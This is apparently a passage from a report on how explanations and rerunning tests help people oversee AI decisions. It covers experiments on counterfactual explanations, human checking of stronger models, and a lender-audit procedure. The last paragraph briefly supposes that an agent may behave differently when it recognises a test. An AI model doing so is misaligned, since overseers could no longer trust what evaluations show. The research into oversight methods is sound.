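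Mertes and colleagues tested alterfactuals with 113 online participants and an imaginary AI system that detected forged historical documents. The system classed a document as forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The year of creation never mattered. Each participant saw alterfactuals, minimal changes, both or neither.

People who saw alterfactuals alone were significantly better than every other group at judging which features were relevant, but they were not significantly better at predicting the system's decisions. Their advantage in judging relevance came mainly from parchment colour, which mattered only for some documents. People who saw both kinds of explanation did worse than those who saw alterfactuals alone, and Mertes and colleagues suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed them.

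This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The researchers moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so the final groups were not randomly assigned. Judging from their statistics, only 45 people remained in the three groups that saw explanations.

Semifactuals have also had some testing. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023) described six loan decisions and had people rate how useful they found statements a bank clerk could make about each. These ratings don't show whether people understood the system, and people may well find a statement useful because it reassures them.

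### Ranges in place of single values

An applicant's debts may rise while she works towards a higher income. The lender could allow for this by giving ranges within which every combination leads to approval, such as an income of £40,000 to £45,000 with debts of £8,000 to £10,000 in her present postcode. Even the worst combination, £40,000 and £10,000, scores exactly 0. The ranges protect her against small changes, but the lowest income in them is £2,000 more than the minimum that would have been enough.

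*Improving understanding and trust in AI* tested ranges of altered values with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. One group saw only the AI system's predictions. The other groups also saw SHAP scores, single altered values or ranges. The single values and ranges showed what would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the system's prediction before they estimated the real price. Only the group given ranges did significantly better than the group given no explanations. For the next 20, participants estimated both the real price and the system's prediction without help, and no group did significantly better than another. Ranges seem to have helped people use a prediction they could see without teaching them how the system worked.

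The paper's conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations is too strong. Single values fell just short of a significant improvement over no explanation (p = 0.079), and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another.

In the last part of the study, people given ranges more often let the system make the estimate. This may have been sensible, because people generally made larger errors when they made the estimate themselves. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not tell whether ranges would also have increased people's trust in a less accurate model.

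Ranges don't solve the problem of omitted features. In this experiment, the researchers barred the search from changing a house's postcode area, energy efficiency or monument status, so a participant could read every explanation without learning how much location affected the model's output.

### Letting people steer the search

If the provider's settings determine which change a reader sees, an obvious solution is to let the reader control those settings. Earlier studies of interactive explanations had mixed results, and in many of them the people with more control also received more information. Kölmel and colleagues therefore let all participants request as many sets of minimal changes as they liked, and varied only who controlled the search.

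The study's 64 participants, students of technical subjects, spent half an hour studying a model with five input features, labelled A to E, three of which affected the outcome. One group used fixed settings. For the second group, the computer chose new settings at random each time. The third group could use sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
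|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases selected plus sets requested) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People who controlled the search explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but did not understand the model any better. They were also more frustrated and found the task more demanding. They often excluded features, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as a way to make the task manageable.

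Participants with fixed settings rated their understanding highest but scored no better than the others on the test. Control over the settings may make people less overconfident by showing them how much they have not explored, or it may just frustrate them and make them feel less competent.

This result is stronger evidence against sliders than against control in general. The features had no meaning, so participants had no particular suspicion to test, and the model was simple enough for every group to do well. A reviewer who suspects a postcode penalty can test it by changing one postcode and rerunning the case, which is far easier than learning how feature weights affect a search. Kölmel and colleagues themselves recommend controls that guide people towards testing particular hypotheses.

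### Starting from what the person would have chosen

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts by predicting the decision the person would probably have made, whereas all the explanations so far start from the system's decision. The program compares the predicted choice with the AI system's and explains only the considerations on which the two differ. Its explanations answer the philosophers' question "why this rather than that?", with the predicted human choice as the foil.

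In their experiment, 628 online participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Most people would choose resistance training, but the system recommends pilates. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that Natalie can do it indoors and in a group.

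Each participant made five choices alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. The researchers made the system recommend the wrong exercise in four of the 14 assisted cases.

| What people saw | Correct during the 14 cases | Wrong advice followed | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
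| Contrast with their own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen the AI's choice contrasted with a likely human choice did significantly better afterwards than people who had seen only the reasons for the AI's choice. Those who had seen a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise got 41% correct, compared with 47% for those who had seen a contrast with a predicted human choice. This difference could be chance, so it's uncertain how much it matters to predict the human choice well.

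Better skills could help an overseer judge a system's recommendations independently, but overreliance did not fall in this experiment. People followed wrong advice just as often with contrastive explanations as with ordinary ones. This may be partly due to the design, because whenever the system recommended a wrong exercise, the explanation contrasted it with another wrong one and so never pointed people towards the right answer. The experiment also measured skills only a few minutes later. People who tend to consider other points of view benefited more than those who don't.

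These contrasts compare two outcomes for the same person, whereas minimal changes alter the person's details. Buçinca and colleagues note that the distinction blurs when there are only two outcomes. A contrast could still help our lender's reviewer. If loan officers go by income and debts alone, a program trained on their past decisions would predict approval for our applicant, who scores 14 without the flag, leaving only the postcode to explain. But if those officers had been turning down people from flagged districts, the program would predict a refusal, and nothing would seem to need explaining.

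### People checking stronger AI systems

As part of research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They also built a program that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The program judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

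The program did worse than people on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, so the researchers assigned those to people and varied how much of the program's work they saw. When people saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the program's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

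People given more directive help, who also saw the program's reasoning and verdict, were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Seeing a verdict with a confidence score also led to overreliance. Seeing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed people significantly.

By a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen to 82.7%. Showing them quotations as evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Overseers who work with one system for months may therefore need different help than volunteers in a short experiment do.

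*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar gains on 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Combining human answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

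Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the suggestions were correct and by a non-significant 5.3 points when they were wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the parts dealt with the topic of a conversation rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive.

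Neither study tested minimal-change explanations, but they suggest that a reviewer may benefit more from material she can check than from a verdict with an argument for it. For our lender, that material would be the applicant's file and the results of running it through the model again with different details.

### Checking the lender's system by rerunning it

A reviewer who can rerun the lender's system doesn't have to rely on the lender's choice of explanation. Suppose she can change any detail of an application but sees only whether it is approved or refused. She starts by varying one feature at a time across its whole realistic range. She records every point where the decision flips, not just the first, because it may flip back further along.

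For our first applicant, this gives all three changes that would have secured the loan. For the second, it gives only changes to income and debts, so her postcode seems not to matter.

Next the reviewer changes the sensitive features directly, whether or not an explanation has mentioned them. She should do this for both approved and refused applicants. The first applicant's colleague in an unflagged postcode would lose the loan if the flag were added. The reviewer should also test features that could stand in for a sensitive one. If the lender replaced the postcode flag with the branch where people applied, changing postcodes would no longer flip any decisions, but people in the same districts might still be disadvantaged.

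She then tests pairs, finding the income and debt limits at both kinds of address. This lets her see the penalty even in the second applicant's case.

| Limit for approval | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest income, flagged postcode | £38,000 | £60,000 |
| Lowest income, unflagged postcode | £18,000 | £40,000 |
| Highest debts, flagged postcode | £6,000 | £0 |
| Highest debts, unflagged postcode | £16,000 | £10,000 |

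The flag raises the required income by £20,000 for both applicants and lowers the permitted debt by £10,000. Changing two features at once also reveals cases where either feature alone is enough for a refusal, which changing one at a time misses. Finding three such features would require changing all three at once.

These results suggest that income must be at least twice debts, plus another £20,000 in a flagged postcode. The reviewer now uses this rule to predict new cases before she runs them. Someone in a flagged postcode who earns £50,000 and owes £16,000 should get a refusal, with a score of −2. Someone there who earns £45,000 and owes £12,000 should get a loan, with a score of 1. A reader who concluded from the letter that £38,000 was enough would get the first case wrong.

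Some of the new cases should be close to the predicted boundary, because almost any rule will correctly predict the easy ones. Others should be a random sample of real applicants. If she predicts 100 random cases and gets them all right, she can be about 95% confident that her rule fails for no more than 3% of such applicants. She still won't know in what order the system checks the features, or whether it will work the same way after an update.

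A reviewer with a queue of applicants can't do all this for each one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, developers monitor a system over many cases and redesign or retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Developers could run the whole procedure before each release, and a compliance officer could repeat the tests of sensitive features on a sample of recent decisions. The reviewer could then consult their results and rerun only the cases that surprise her.

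The number of model runs grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and trying ten values of each feature in a pair takes 19,000 runs, which is manageable for a fast model. The hospital network that Mothilal and colleagues examined has 222 features, which form 24,531 pairs and would need about 2.5 million runs.

A reviewer can't test every possible change to a long text. A 1,000-word document contains 499,500 pairs of words that she could delete, and she could also replace or rearrange words. Many of the edited texts would be nonsense, and a model's response to nonsense is little evidence of how it treats real documents. She can change a name, a stated nationality or a particular claim, but she can't list every change that would matter.

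Tests on agents have to be repeated because an agent may act differently each time. Instructions of 20 sentences contain 190 pairs of sentences, so altering each pair in turn and running each version 100 times would take 19,000 episodes, some of them hours long. Investigators therefore have to choose a few suspected influences and test whether those influences predict how the agent acts in new situations. Even successful predictions may not hold in real use if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.
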